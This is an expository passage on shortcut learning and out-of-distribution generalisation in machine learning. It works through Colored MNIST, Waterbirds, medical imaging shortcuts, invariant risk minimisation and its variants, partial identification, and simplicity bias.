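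More images from the same source would not help, because they would show the same two combinations. A better optimiser cannot help either, because all four rules already have zero error. New seeds may produce different rules, but nothing in the data identifies the intended one. Teney and colleagues use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information the task requires. Here the only missing fact is that the label refers to shape.

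Suppose the digit always determines the label, and colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images. The digit rule then has the lowest risk, but training may still not find it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using a linear classifier with 300 inputs. One input was the label itself, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier had 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 10⁻⁹. On data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

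The shortcut input is so large that a small weight on it is enough to classify most examples correctly. The classifier then fitted the hundred or so exceptions by memorising their noise. Gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Puli and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, this solution relies more on the shortcut than on the input that settles the label.

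A better optimiser for the same loss would not have helped, since the loss was already almost zero. Puli and colleagues achieved nearly perfect test accuracy by switching to a loss that starts to rise again when the classifier becomes too confident in a correct answer. More data should also help, because their proof requires many more noise inputs than exceptions, and a large enough dataset contains too many exceptions to memorise.

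The same researchers tested four modified losses on photographs. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label and the background is the shortcut. In CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is visible in the picture, and gender is the shortcut. They chose settings by average accuracy across the two classes, without using labels for background or gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% with ERM to between 74.5% and 78.7% on Waterbirds, and from 57.5% to between 70.3% and 76.7% on CelebA. These figures are rough because each method was run with only two seeds, but they suggest that part of ERM's failure came from the loss rather than from missing information.

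Even when the digit settles the label, the exceptions rule out reliance on colour for the colours that occur in training, but not for new ones. Ahuja and colleagues give an example with one input for shape and one for colour, each equal to 0 or 1. Any linear classifier that gives shape more weight than colour can avoid all training errors. Suppose the weights are 1 for shape and 0.5 for colour, and the classifier answers 1 when the total exceeds 0.75. If a new domain has a more intense green with the value 2, colour alone contributes 1.0, so the classifier answers 1 for every digit in that green. Adding training domains with the original two colours would not reveal the problem.

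In Colored MNIST, the labels of a random quarter of the images were reversed, and each image was then coloured to match its new label, with some errors. Shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains and, unlike shape, gives a clue to which labels were reversed.

For a given label, the errors in shape and colour are independent, so we can multiply the rates. Over the two training domains together:

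- both agree with the label on 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of images
- only the digit agrees on 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25%
- only the colour agrees on 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25%
- neither agrees on 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75%

When the two features point to different labels, colour is right almost twice as often as shape. The best ID predictor therefore follows colour and scores 63.75 + 21.25 = 85%. In the test domain it scores 10%, well below chance. The shape rule scores 75% in both settings, but anyone who chose between the two by ID validation would reject it because its ID accuracy is ten points lower.

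More data does not change this. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on between 1,000 and 60,000 images from Colored MNIST, running ten trials at each size, and ERM did badly in the test domain at every size. They also prove, for a family of simpler models, that ERM uses the spurious feature even with infinite data. Nearly all networks trained from new seeds should also follow colour, and a better optimiser would only bring their accuracy closer to 85% in training and 10% at test.

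They also built a version in which the digit settles the label but colour matches the label just as often as in the original. Invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features with a stable relation to the label, clearly beat ERM on the original but did no better than ERM on this version. A benchmark that included only one version would give a misleading picture of the method, although the colours change in the same way in both.

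Partially informative features do not always lead to structural conflict. If colour agreed with the label on 70% of training images, it would still give a clue to the reversed labels. But when the two features disagreed, the digit would be right more often (on 22.5% of all images, against 17.5% for colour). The most accurate classifier would therefore follow the digit and use colour only to adjust its confidence.

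### Ink marks and chest drains

Doctors sometimes draw ink marks on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on these marks. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were marks beside them, and so gave significantly more false alarms.

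An ink mark is evidence of a doctor's opinion, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, such as how thick the lesion feels. So if two lesions look the same, the marked one is more likely to be cancer, and the best ID predictor has to use the mark. This is a structural conflict if the network is meant to help with the diagnosis, because it will then see the lesion before anyone has drawn on it.

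Chest drains are a less clear case. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often insert a tube to drain the air. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most X-rays labelled as pneumothorax already show a drain, and that performance was far worse on those without one. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, since nobody has treated them yet. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found, in two collections of X-rays, that models assigned higher confidence to pneumothorax when a drain was present. This held for both men and women, and for both positive and negative labels.

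Whether a drain adds information depends on how the X-rays were labelled. In ChestX-ray14, a large public collection, the labels come from radiology reports, and nobody verified them image by image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images taken after treatment have positive labels. If the air is already gone, the drain may be the best evidence in the image for the recorded label. The visible signs of pneumothorax are then only partially informative about the label, as the digit is in Colored MNIST.

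In another collection, SIIM-ACR, a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax on the image. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) treats an image as positive if it has such an outline, and uses training sets in which 75% of the positive images show a drain. If the radiologist judged by the visible air alone, that air determines the label and the drain adds no information about it. A network that relies on drains would then be making an avoidable mistake, like the linear classifier that used the shortcut even though another input was the label itself. The same shortcut can therefore cause structural conflict in one dataset and not in another.

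### When human labelling gives full information

In ordinary image classification, annotators name the object in the same image that the model will receive. The background may have influenced which photographs people took, but it does not affect the annotator's answer once the object is visible. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) conclude that most human-labelled datasets have fully informative invariant features. Random labelling errors do not change this, as long as they are unrelated to the background.

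The intended features may not settle the label when an object is blurred. An annotator who cannot make out a bird may guess from the lake behind it, and the lake then helps to predict the label even when everything visible about the bird is known. Something similar can happen if annotators see a sharp original and the model receives a small, compressed copy. The detail that settled the label may be lost while the background is still easy to recognise.

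Many medical labels come from a source other than the image, such as a biopsy result, a diagnosis in a report, or whether the patient later died. An image rarely contains everything that determines such a label, so any trace of what the doctors knew or did can add information. So can the choice of scanner or hospital, if sicker patients tend to go to one of them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give the example of pneumonia, which is correlated with features of the X-ray that come from how each hospital takes it.

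### Telling the two failures apart

Variation between training runs is fairly good evidence of underspecification. Failure in every run is much weaker evidence of structural conflict, because the runs may all produce models that rely on the same feature even when several features predict the label equally well.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, demonstrated this with images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, an item of clothing, a house number and a small photograph of an object. In training, every block predicted the label. Each of four test sets kept one block predictive and randomised the others. They trained 32 networks at a time and repeated this five times, with ordinary training and with several popular regularisers. All the networks used only the handwritten digit and scored no better than chance on the other three test sets. The task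 was completely ambiguous, but a seed test would have suggested structural conflict. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed the networks to differ, some learned to use other blocks.

Language models that write code may show a similar pattern. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes experiments by Richter and Papadakis, who sampled many solutions to the same programming task. The models tended to keep to one interpretation. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this interpretation was wrong for 18% to 32% of tasks, and making the requirements more ambiguous raised the rate of such errors by up to 5.5 times. The parallel to the seed experiments is loose, because Richter and Papadakis sampled repeatedly from trained models rather than retraining them.

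The two failures can also occur together. In their 2022 paper on ID and OOD performance, Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained on the tumour dataset Camelyon17, which differed only in their training seed. They retrained each network's last layer with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. The ten original networks differed in OOD accuracy despite having similar ID accuracy, as we would expect in an underspecified task. But for nearly every network, the retrained versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy, which suggests a conflict.

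They found a similar trade-off on Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label. A perfect bird recogniser would have no trade-off, but a network that cannot recognise every bird can gain ID accuracy by using the background. Whether the trade-off arises in practice therefore also depends on how well the network extracts the intended feature.

A more direct test is to remove the suspected feature and retrain. On grey copies of Colored MNIST, the best possible ID accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, which shows that colour was adding information about the label. In the two versions where the digit always agrees with the label, the best possible accuracy stays at 100%. We can tell those two versions apart by counting the training images on which shape and colour disagree. D'Amour and colleagues' kidney-injury experiment without time information was also a test of this kind.

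This test works only for a feature someone has thought of and can remove cleanly. Erasing a chest drain, for example, may also erase signs of disease behind it. A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the intended features may contain the information in a form the network cannot yet extract.

Information theory offers a way to measure what the intended features lack. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, divide the information that two features contain about a label into four parts: what is unique to each, what they share, and what appears only when we combine them. For a spurious feature B and an intended feature F, the unique information in B is

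Uni(Y : B | F) = min over Q of I_Q(Y; B | F),

where I_Q(Y; B | F) is the information that B adds about Y for someone who knows F. The minimum is over all joint distributions Q that preserve the relation of each feature to the label, while the relation between the two features may change.

The unique information in colour is zero whenever the digit determines the label. In Colored MNIST, colour contains 0.39 bits of information about the label and shape contains 0.19. If we flip the prediction from colour at random one time in seven, it agrees with the label exactly 75% of the time, as shape does. Colour can therefore replace shape as a predictor, but no processing of shape can raise its agreement with the label to colour's 85%. The unique information in colour is the difference between 0.39 and 0.19, or 0.20 bits.

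Unique information is much harder to estimate for photographs. Halder and colleagues first compress the images with a neural network and sort them into clusters. On Waterbirds, they estimate that the unique information in the background is far greater than any information in the bird. But the background's unique information must be exactly zero, because the bird settles the label. Their estimate probably reflects which information survives the compression. This may help to predict what a network will learn, but it does not show that the bird lacks information about the label.

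The measure can also be zero when there is structural conflict. In another variant of Colored MNIST by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, the colour depends only on whether they reversed the label. With equal numbers of each label, colour alone does not help predict the label. But a predictor that reads the digit and reverses its answer when the colour indicates a reversed label scores 85% in training and 10% in the test domain. ERM's measured error in the test domain was about 70%. A search for features that correlate with the label would have missed the risk from colour.

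## What several training domains can and cannot identify

Colored MNIST's training images come from two domains. Ordinary training pools them, and in the pooled data colour predicts the label better than shape does. If we keep the domains apart, we also see that colour agrees with the label more often in one than in the other, while shape agrees equally often in both. Several training methods use such differences to look for the intended feature. Whether they can find it depends on how the training domains differ, how many there are, and what we assume about the test domains.

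### No guarantee without a limit on the test domains

Let E_all be the set of domains in which a predictor may have to work, and R^e(f) the expected loss of predictor f in domain e. A cautious designer would want a low loss even in the worst domain:

min over f of max over e in E_all of R^e(f).

Ahuja and colleagues point out that if there are two labels and E_all is unrestricted, no method can get this worst-case error rate below 100%. For any predictor, E_all contains a domain where the correct label is always the opposite of the predicted one. This is true whatever the training data, so collecting more data cannot help.

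For a pneumonia detector, this domain would be a hospital where every X-ray that the detector calls healthy shows pneumonia, and every other X-ray shows none. No such hospital exists, but ruling it out requires an assumption about hospitals, and every guarantee needs an assumption of this kind.

One option is to treat domains as random draws. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, assume that training domains and future domains come independently from the same distribution over domains. Suppose there are n training domains with m examples each, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every predictor in the family F then satisfies

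average loss on new domains ≤ average training loss + 2R_mn(F) + 2R_n(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The two R terms are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the family can fit pure noise. The last term depends only on the number of domains. For δ = 0.05 and three hospitals, it is 2.35, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. It falls to 0.24 with 300 hospitals and to 0.1 with about 1,660. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but three hospitals are clearly a very small sample, however many X-rays each supplies.

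The bound also applies only to the average loss over new domains. Li and colleagues use a standard inequality to extend it to most individual domains. With probability at least 1 − κ, the loss on a new domain is at most the average plus √((1 − κ)/κ) standard deviations. If a detector's error averages 10% across hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, its error at a new hospital is at most 25% with at least 90% probability. A worst-case guarantee from a handful of domains needs a stronger assumption, usually that some relation between input and label is the same in every domain.

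### Why the source of each example matters

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in the other 90% do. The link between cows and grass varies between the countries, which is a reason to distrust it. Researchers usually shuffle such data together before training, which removes the evidence of this variation.

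*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much information the shuffling can destroy. It compares Colored MNIST with MCOLOR, which reverses the roles so that colour has the stable relation to the label and shape is spurious. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

| Dataset and feature | One domain | Other domain | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
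| Colored MNIST, colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| MCOLOR, shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| MCOLOR, colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

After pooling, shape, colour and label have the same joint distribution in both datasets. An algorithm that receives only the pooled images cannot tell which dataset it has, so whatever it learns will generalise badly on at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled distribution that contains spurious features, some other process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features. More pooled data would not help, but in this example a record of which domain each image came from is enough to tell the two datasets apart.

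### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training objective that uses this record. It divides a predictor into a feature extractor Φ and a final classifier w, and solves

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄ in every training domain e.

A single final classifier must be the best one for the features Φ(X) in every training domain. For the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, this requires the expected label given Φ(X) to be the same in every domain. In Colored MNIST, colour fails this requirement because a green image has label 1 with probability 0.8 in one domain and 0.9 in the other. Shape meets it because the label matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both. If the loss were the number of errors, "green means 1" would be the best use of colour in both domains, so the constraint would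 not exclude colour.

The exact problem is hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues propose a practical version called IRMv1, which minimises

Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here Φ is the whole predictor and w is a single number that rescales its output. If some rescaling would reduce the loss in a domain, the derivative is not zero and the penalty is positive. λ sets the weight of this penalty.

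Their two-input regression example shows how this works. In a domain with variance σ², the data come from

X₁ ~ N(0, σ²)

Y = X₁ + N(0, σ²)

X₂ = Y + N(0, 1)

so X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. The training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
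| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both domains, but its training error is much larger. Its mean squared error is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, while that of the regression on both inputs stays below 1. But if a test domain fixed X₂ at one million, the regression on both inputs would be wrong by more than 900,000. Predicting Y = X₁ is the only linear rule whose error stays bounded when X₁ and X₂ may change in any way and the noise in Y is bounded.

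Two domains are enough for IRM to find this rule. For a prediction aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative in the penalty is zero when

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

The bracket does not depend on σ², so the equation can hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket and b² are both zero. Then b = 0, and a is either 0 or 1. With a = 0, the predictor always outputs zero, which is invariant but useless, and a = 1 has the lower loss.

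Other ways of using the two domains fail on this example. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the error in the worst training domain amounts to minimising some weighted average of the domain errors. The resulting predictor still relies mostly on X₂. Methods that match the features' distribution across domains, such as CORAL, would penalise the use of X₁, the only reliable input, because its variance differs between the domains.

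### How many domains IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove a guarantee for linear regression, which Ahuja and colleagues restate. Suppose that in every domain

Y = w*·Z_inv + ε and X = S(Z_inv, Z_spu),

where Z_inv and Z_spu are the invariant and spurious features, S is an invertible matrix that mixes them into d observed inputs, and ε is noise that is independent of Z_inv, with mean zero and variance at most σ²_sup. The weights w* are the same everywhere, but the features and the noise may otherwise change arbitrarily. If there are more than 2d training domains, and they differ enough from one another (a condition called linear general position), every solution of IRM other than the trivial zero one has an expected squared error of at most σ²_sup in every domain.

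This is a strong result because it holds even when spurious features take values far outside the training range. But with 100 inputs, the theorem requires more than 200 domains, and the datasets in DomainBed have between three and six. The two-input example shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, though we still shouldn't expect a few domains to be enough for a problem with many features.

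*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites Rosenfeld and colleagues' guarantee that IRMv1 finds the best invariant classifier when there are more domains than spurious features. It reports that IRMv1 can fail even then if each domain has too little data, because the penalty can be close to zero for a predictor that still uses spurious features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting with more than one invariant predictor, where IRM picks the one with the lowest training loss, which generalises worse.

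### When nobody recorded the domains

Some methods try to reconstruct the domains from the pooled data. EIIL trains an ordinary model first and uses it to infer a division into domains. LfF gives more weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. Lin and colleagues tested both on Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, with test domains in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time:

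| Method | Uses domain labels | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM given only the intended feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL did slightly better than IRM on Colored MNIST without any domain labels, but it scored only 17.8% on MCOLOR. EIIL works if the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature. In MCOLOR the first model relies on colour, which is the intended feature, and EIIL then moves away from it. A researcher who saw only the Colored MNIST result might conclude that domain labels are unnecessary.

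Lin and colleagues propose a compromise, called ZIN, for data with extra information Z, such as the time or place of each recording. A function of Z assigns the examples to K groups. Training looks for the grouping that maximises an IRM-style penalty, and for the predictor that does best under this grouping. Lin and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions on Z for the method to find the invariant features in a fairly general setting.

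The choice of Z can determine which feature looks invariant. Suppose Z recorded, for each Colored MNIST image, whether its shape agreed with its label. If the images were split by Z, shape would always match the label in one group and never in the other, while colour would match it 85% of the time in both, so colour would look invariant. Whoever chooses Z therefore has to know that it reflects differences between domains and not errors in the labels. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), a successor to this work, notes a further assumption, that the training domains are mixtures of a fixed number of linearly independent basic domains.

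### Classification when the intended features settle the label

IRM's guarantee for regression does not carry over to classification. The clearest counterexample is Ahuja and colleagues' task from the previous section, with one input for shape and one for colour. The classifier answers 1 when

w_inv·x_inv + w_spu·x_spu ≥ ½(w_inv + w_spu).

Every classifier with w_inv > |w_spu| has zero error in every training domain. If we count errors as the loss, each of these classifiers is optimal in every domain and so satisfies IRM's constraint. IRM therefore cannot distinguish between them, even with infinitely many domains like these.

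The classifiers differ only on colour values outside the training range, such as the more intense green. If w_spu is positive and the shape indicates 0, the classifier wrongly answers 1 once the colour value reaches ½ + w_inv/(2w_spu). Reducing w_spu raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. With w_inv = 1 and w_spu = 0.1, for example, the threshold is 5.5. Only a classifier with w_spu = 0 is correct for every colour value.

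Regression avoids this problem because its targets are exact numbers. If the spurious input adds no information about the target beyond what the invariant inputs provide, any weight on it increases the squared error, so even ERM gives it no weight. In classification, the label only determines which side of the boundary an example must be on, and many boundaries put every example on the correct side.

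Ahuja and colleagues describe what is missing in terms of support, the set of values that a feature takes with positive probability. They prove that if the training values of the invariant features are bounded and there is a gap between the two classes, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the best possible error in every domain. At least two boundaries fit in the gap, either could have produced the labels, and a test domain may consist of examples that the two boundaries classify differently. A guarantee therefore requires the invariant features to take only values seen in training.

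If the test data also contain only combinations of invariant and spurious features seen in training, both ERM and IRM succeed, and a classifier may use the spurious feature without harm. If the spurious features can take new values, both methods fail. Keeping each feature within its own training range is not enough. For example, with two colours and two shapes, if colour always matches shape in training, every colour and every shape occurs but only half of the combinations do.

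Waterbirds seems to satisfy support overlap, because all four combinations of bird and background occur in training and the condition allows their proportions to change. ERM's worst-group accuracy was still only 60% to 74%. The theorem concerns linear classifiers that achieve the lowest possible expected error, whereas a network can memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds over land, so overlap does not guarantee success in practice.

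### The information bottleneck

To handle new values of the spurious features, Ahuja and colleagues add a preference for features that carry as little information about the input as possible, a form of the information bottleneck principle. Their method, IB-IRM, picks the predictor with the lowest entropy among those that have low error and satisfy IRM's constraint. IB-ERM is the same method without the constraint.

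In the two-feature example, suppose colour matches shape 90% of the time. Shape alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and shape and colour together have 1.47 bits. Both representations allow zero error, so the bottleneck selects shape alone because it has lower entropy. Colour alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, but predicting the label from it produces errors. If colour matched the label perfectly in training, the bottleneck could not distinguish between shape and colour.

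The invariance constraint is still necessary when the intended features are only partially informative. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is present, except that some labels are flipped at random, and a spurious feature matches the label more often than this rule does. The two intended features together have 2 bits of entropy and the spurious feature has 1, so the bottleneck alone would select the spurious one. IRM's constraint excludes the spurious feature because its relation to the label varies between domains.

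Ahuja and colleagues prove that this combination works in both cases. With fully informative features, IB-IRM and IB-ERM succeed even if spurious features take new values, provided the invariant ones do not, while IRM and ERM fail. With partially informative features in linear regression, IB-IRM and IRM succeed given more than 2d domains, while IB-ERM and ERM fail. Their practical version adds the variance of the predictor's output to the IRMv1 loss, because limiting the variance also limits the entropy.

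The variance term also speeds up learning. In the two-feature example, gradient descent on the usual ERM loss eventually removes the weight on colour, but very slowly. In one calculation with a 90% match, the ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight fell to 0.001 with the variance term, but was still at least 0.09 with ERM after the same time. By the formula above, a colour value of about 6 would be enough to make the ERM classifier misclassify an example, compared with about 500 for the classifier trained with the variance term.

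Tests on small synthetic classification problems mostly agree with the theory. The table shows error rates:

| Intended features | Training domains | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Partially informative | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Partially informative | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

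Going from three to six domains helped IRM only when the features were partially informative. The results in the last row are rough, with standard deviations of 18 to 20 points. IB-IRM's 43% is harder to explain, since the theory predicts success there. Poor tuning may be the reason, because IB-IRM has two penalties to balance.

The two variants of Colored MNIST give a similar picture. The table shows accuracy in the test domain:

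| Variant | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, digit partially informative | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Digit fully informative | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |

On the original, IRM scores 67.0%, 50 points above ERM. This is close to the 66.4% that Lin and colleagues measured and not far below the 75% that a perfect digit classifier would score. On the other variant, IRM beats ERM by about one point. IB-ERM ties for the best score on that variant but reaches only chance level on the original. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when the kind of task is unknown. That is sensible in theory, but the synthetic test with six domains shows that it is not always safe.

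### Partial identification

The guarantees above apply only if the training domains determine the invariant rule. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study how well any method can do when the training domains determine only part of it. They use a linear model in which

X_e = A_e + η

Y_e = β*·X_e + ξ

in each domain e. The shift A_e varies between domains and is independent of the noise. The weights β* and the distribution of the noise (η, ξ) are the same everywhere, but η and ξ may be correlated, for example because a hidden cause affects both the inputs and the target. One training domain, numbered 0, has no shift.

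Comparing another domain with this one gives

E[X_eY_e] − E[X₀Y₀] = E[A_eA_eᵀ]β*,

so the data determine β* only along directions in which some training domain has shifted. Two sets of parameters are observationally equivalent if they imply the same training distributions (Kostin and colleagues compare only means and covariances). No amount of data from the same training domains can distinguish them.

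The robust risk of a predictor is its largest expected squared error over all allowed test shifts. It depends on the true parameters, so the training data don't determine it if equivalent parameters imply different values. Kostin and colleagues therefore define the worst-case robust risk as the largest robust risk over all equivalent parameters.

A case with two inputs shows what this involves. Let u₁, u₂ and ε be independent noise, with u₁ and u₂ having variance 1, and let

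X₁ = u₁ + A₁

X₂ = u₂ + A₂

Y = X₁ + β₂X₂ + u₁ + (1 − β₂)u₂ + ε.

The training domains shift only X₁, so A₂ = 0 and X₂ = u₂. The terms with β₂ then cancel, leaving Y = X₁ + u₁ + u₂ + ε. The training data are therefore identical whether β₂ = 1, so that X₂ itself raises Y, or β₂ = −1, so that X₂ lowers Y but a hidden cause that raises both outweighs this effect.

At test time X₂ may shift too. Write s₁ and s₂ for the average squares of A₁ and A₂. If only one input shifts at a time, the predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has the expected squared error

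(2 − b₁)² + s₁(1 − b₁)² + (1 − b₂)² + s₂(β₂ − b₂)²,

plus the variance of ε, which no predictor can avoid. We can now compare three predictors. Ordinary least squares (OLS), which is ERM for this problem, minimises the error on the pooled training data. If s₁ averages 1 there, it chooses b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ = 1. Anchor regression prepares for larger shifts in the directions seen in training. If it prepares for s₁ = 10, it chooses b₁ = 1.09 and b₂ = 1. The worst-case robust predictor also prepares for s₂ = 2, on the assumption that β₂ lies between −1 and 1. It chooses b₁ = 1.09 and b₂ = 0, so it ignores X₂ completely.

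| Predictor | Only X₁ shifts (s₁ = 10) | Only X₂ shifts (s₂ = 2), β₂ = 1 | Only X₂ shifts (s₂ = 2), β₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 2.75 | 0.25 | 8.25 |
| Anchor regression | 0.91 | 0.83 | 8.83 |
| Worst-case robust | 1.91 | 3.83 | 3.83 |

Anchor regression is the best of the three when the test shift resembles the training shifts. When the other input shifts, it does worse than OLS, because it sacrifices useful information in X₁ for protection against a shift that does not happen. The worst-case robust predictor is much better than both if β₂ = −1 and much worse if β₂ = 1. We cannot tell from the training data which value is correct, so the choice of predictor depends on how much we want to protect against the worst case.

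For large shifts in X₂, the worst-case error of OLS and anchor regression grows by 4 for each unit of s₂, while the cautious predictor's grows by 1, and no predictor can do better. Kostin and colleagues prove the same pattern for any number of inputs. Anchor regression is optimal against shifts in the directions seen in training, but not against large shifts in new directions, where the best predictor does not use the inputs along those directions. The result requires a limit on the size of β*, because without one the worst-case error could be infinite.

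A further experiment tested whether the order of methods changes on real data, using measurements of gene activity in 162,751 single cells. Some cells were unaltered, and in others biologists had suppressed one gene. The task, repeated for 28 target genes, was to predict the target gene's activity from the activity of the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined 10,691 unaltered cells with only 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had a different input gene suppressed, so the shift was in a direction absent from training.

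When the test shifts included no new directions, anchor regression and the related method DRIG had the lowest errors. Once a third of the test cells had a new gene suppressed, both did worse than OLS. The worst-case robust predictor then did better than all three, and its advantage grew with the share of new directions. Its error also changed relatively little as the shifts became stronger, while those of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably. Kostin and colleagues plot mean squared errors on a scale from about 0.1 to 0.5, and each point is an average over 84 fitted models (three training sets for each of 28 target genes).

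This is only one dataset, with three inputs per problem and settings that the researchers fixed in advance, including the assumed limit on the unidentified part of β*. Still, with the same methods and training data, changing only which gene was suppressed in the test cells reversed the ranking of anchor regression and OLS. Similarly, three hospitals that differ in their scanners would give the radiology department little protection if the fourth differs in the age of its patients. Kostin and colleagues suggest that their calculation could also help choose the next experiment, by finding the parameter values under which the current model would do worst and collecting data where those values would make a difference.

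## What decides which feature a network uses

When several features fit the training data, the training procedure determines which ones a network uses, and the outcome is often predictable. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images made of four blocks, and all the networks used the block with the handwritten digit, although the other three predicted the label just as well. More than one influence usually contributes to such preferences.

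### Cues that predict the label equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of simple figures in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each determined the label. The test set contained every combination of cue values. The researchers scored each network four times, using a different cue as the correct answer each time. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour is the correct answer and 33.3% when any other cue is the correct answer.

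The researchers trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, each with ten sets of initial weights. All three relied mainly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer did no better than chance on the other cues, while ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When the researchers stopped the top cue from predicting the label, the networks relied on the next one instead.

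The ranking of the drawn cues matches how large a network each one needs. Scimeca and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-20 to find the smallest version that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They connect this to a theoretical result that a network with random weights computes a function f with probability at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and a and b are constants. Complex functions are therefore rare among random networks, and training is more likely to end at a simple one. This is only a partial explanation, because training does not draw weights at random and four cues are few for testing a ranking.

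### Simplicity bias

The tendency to learn simple functions is called simplicity bias. It is often useful, and many researchers think it is why large networks generalise at all. But Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can make a network ignore better features. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. If all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in seven bands along the feature, the boundary needs six pieces.

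In one experiment, each example had one simple input and 49 complex ones. Each complex input was enough to determine the label, through a seven-band pattern. The simple input separated the classes for 90% of examples and was uninformative for the rest, so a single threshold on it was right 95% of the time. Fully connected networks reached 94% to 95% test accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the simple input between test examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were not using the complex inputs. Yet the same kinds of network reached 100% when trained without the simple input. Simplicity bias lowered even in-distribution accuracy in this experiment, and an extensive search over learning rates and other settings did not fix it.

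Shah and colleagues prove that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on a simpler version of this data, its weights on the simple input grow within a few training steps, while those on the complex input barely change. A likely reason is that using the simple input soon removes most of the loss, which leaves little gradient for learning anything else.

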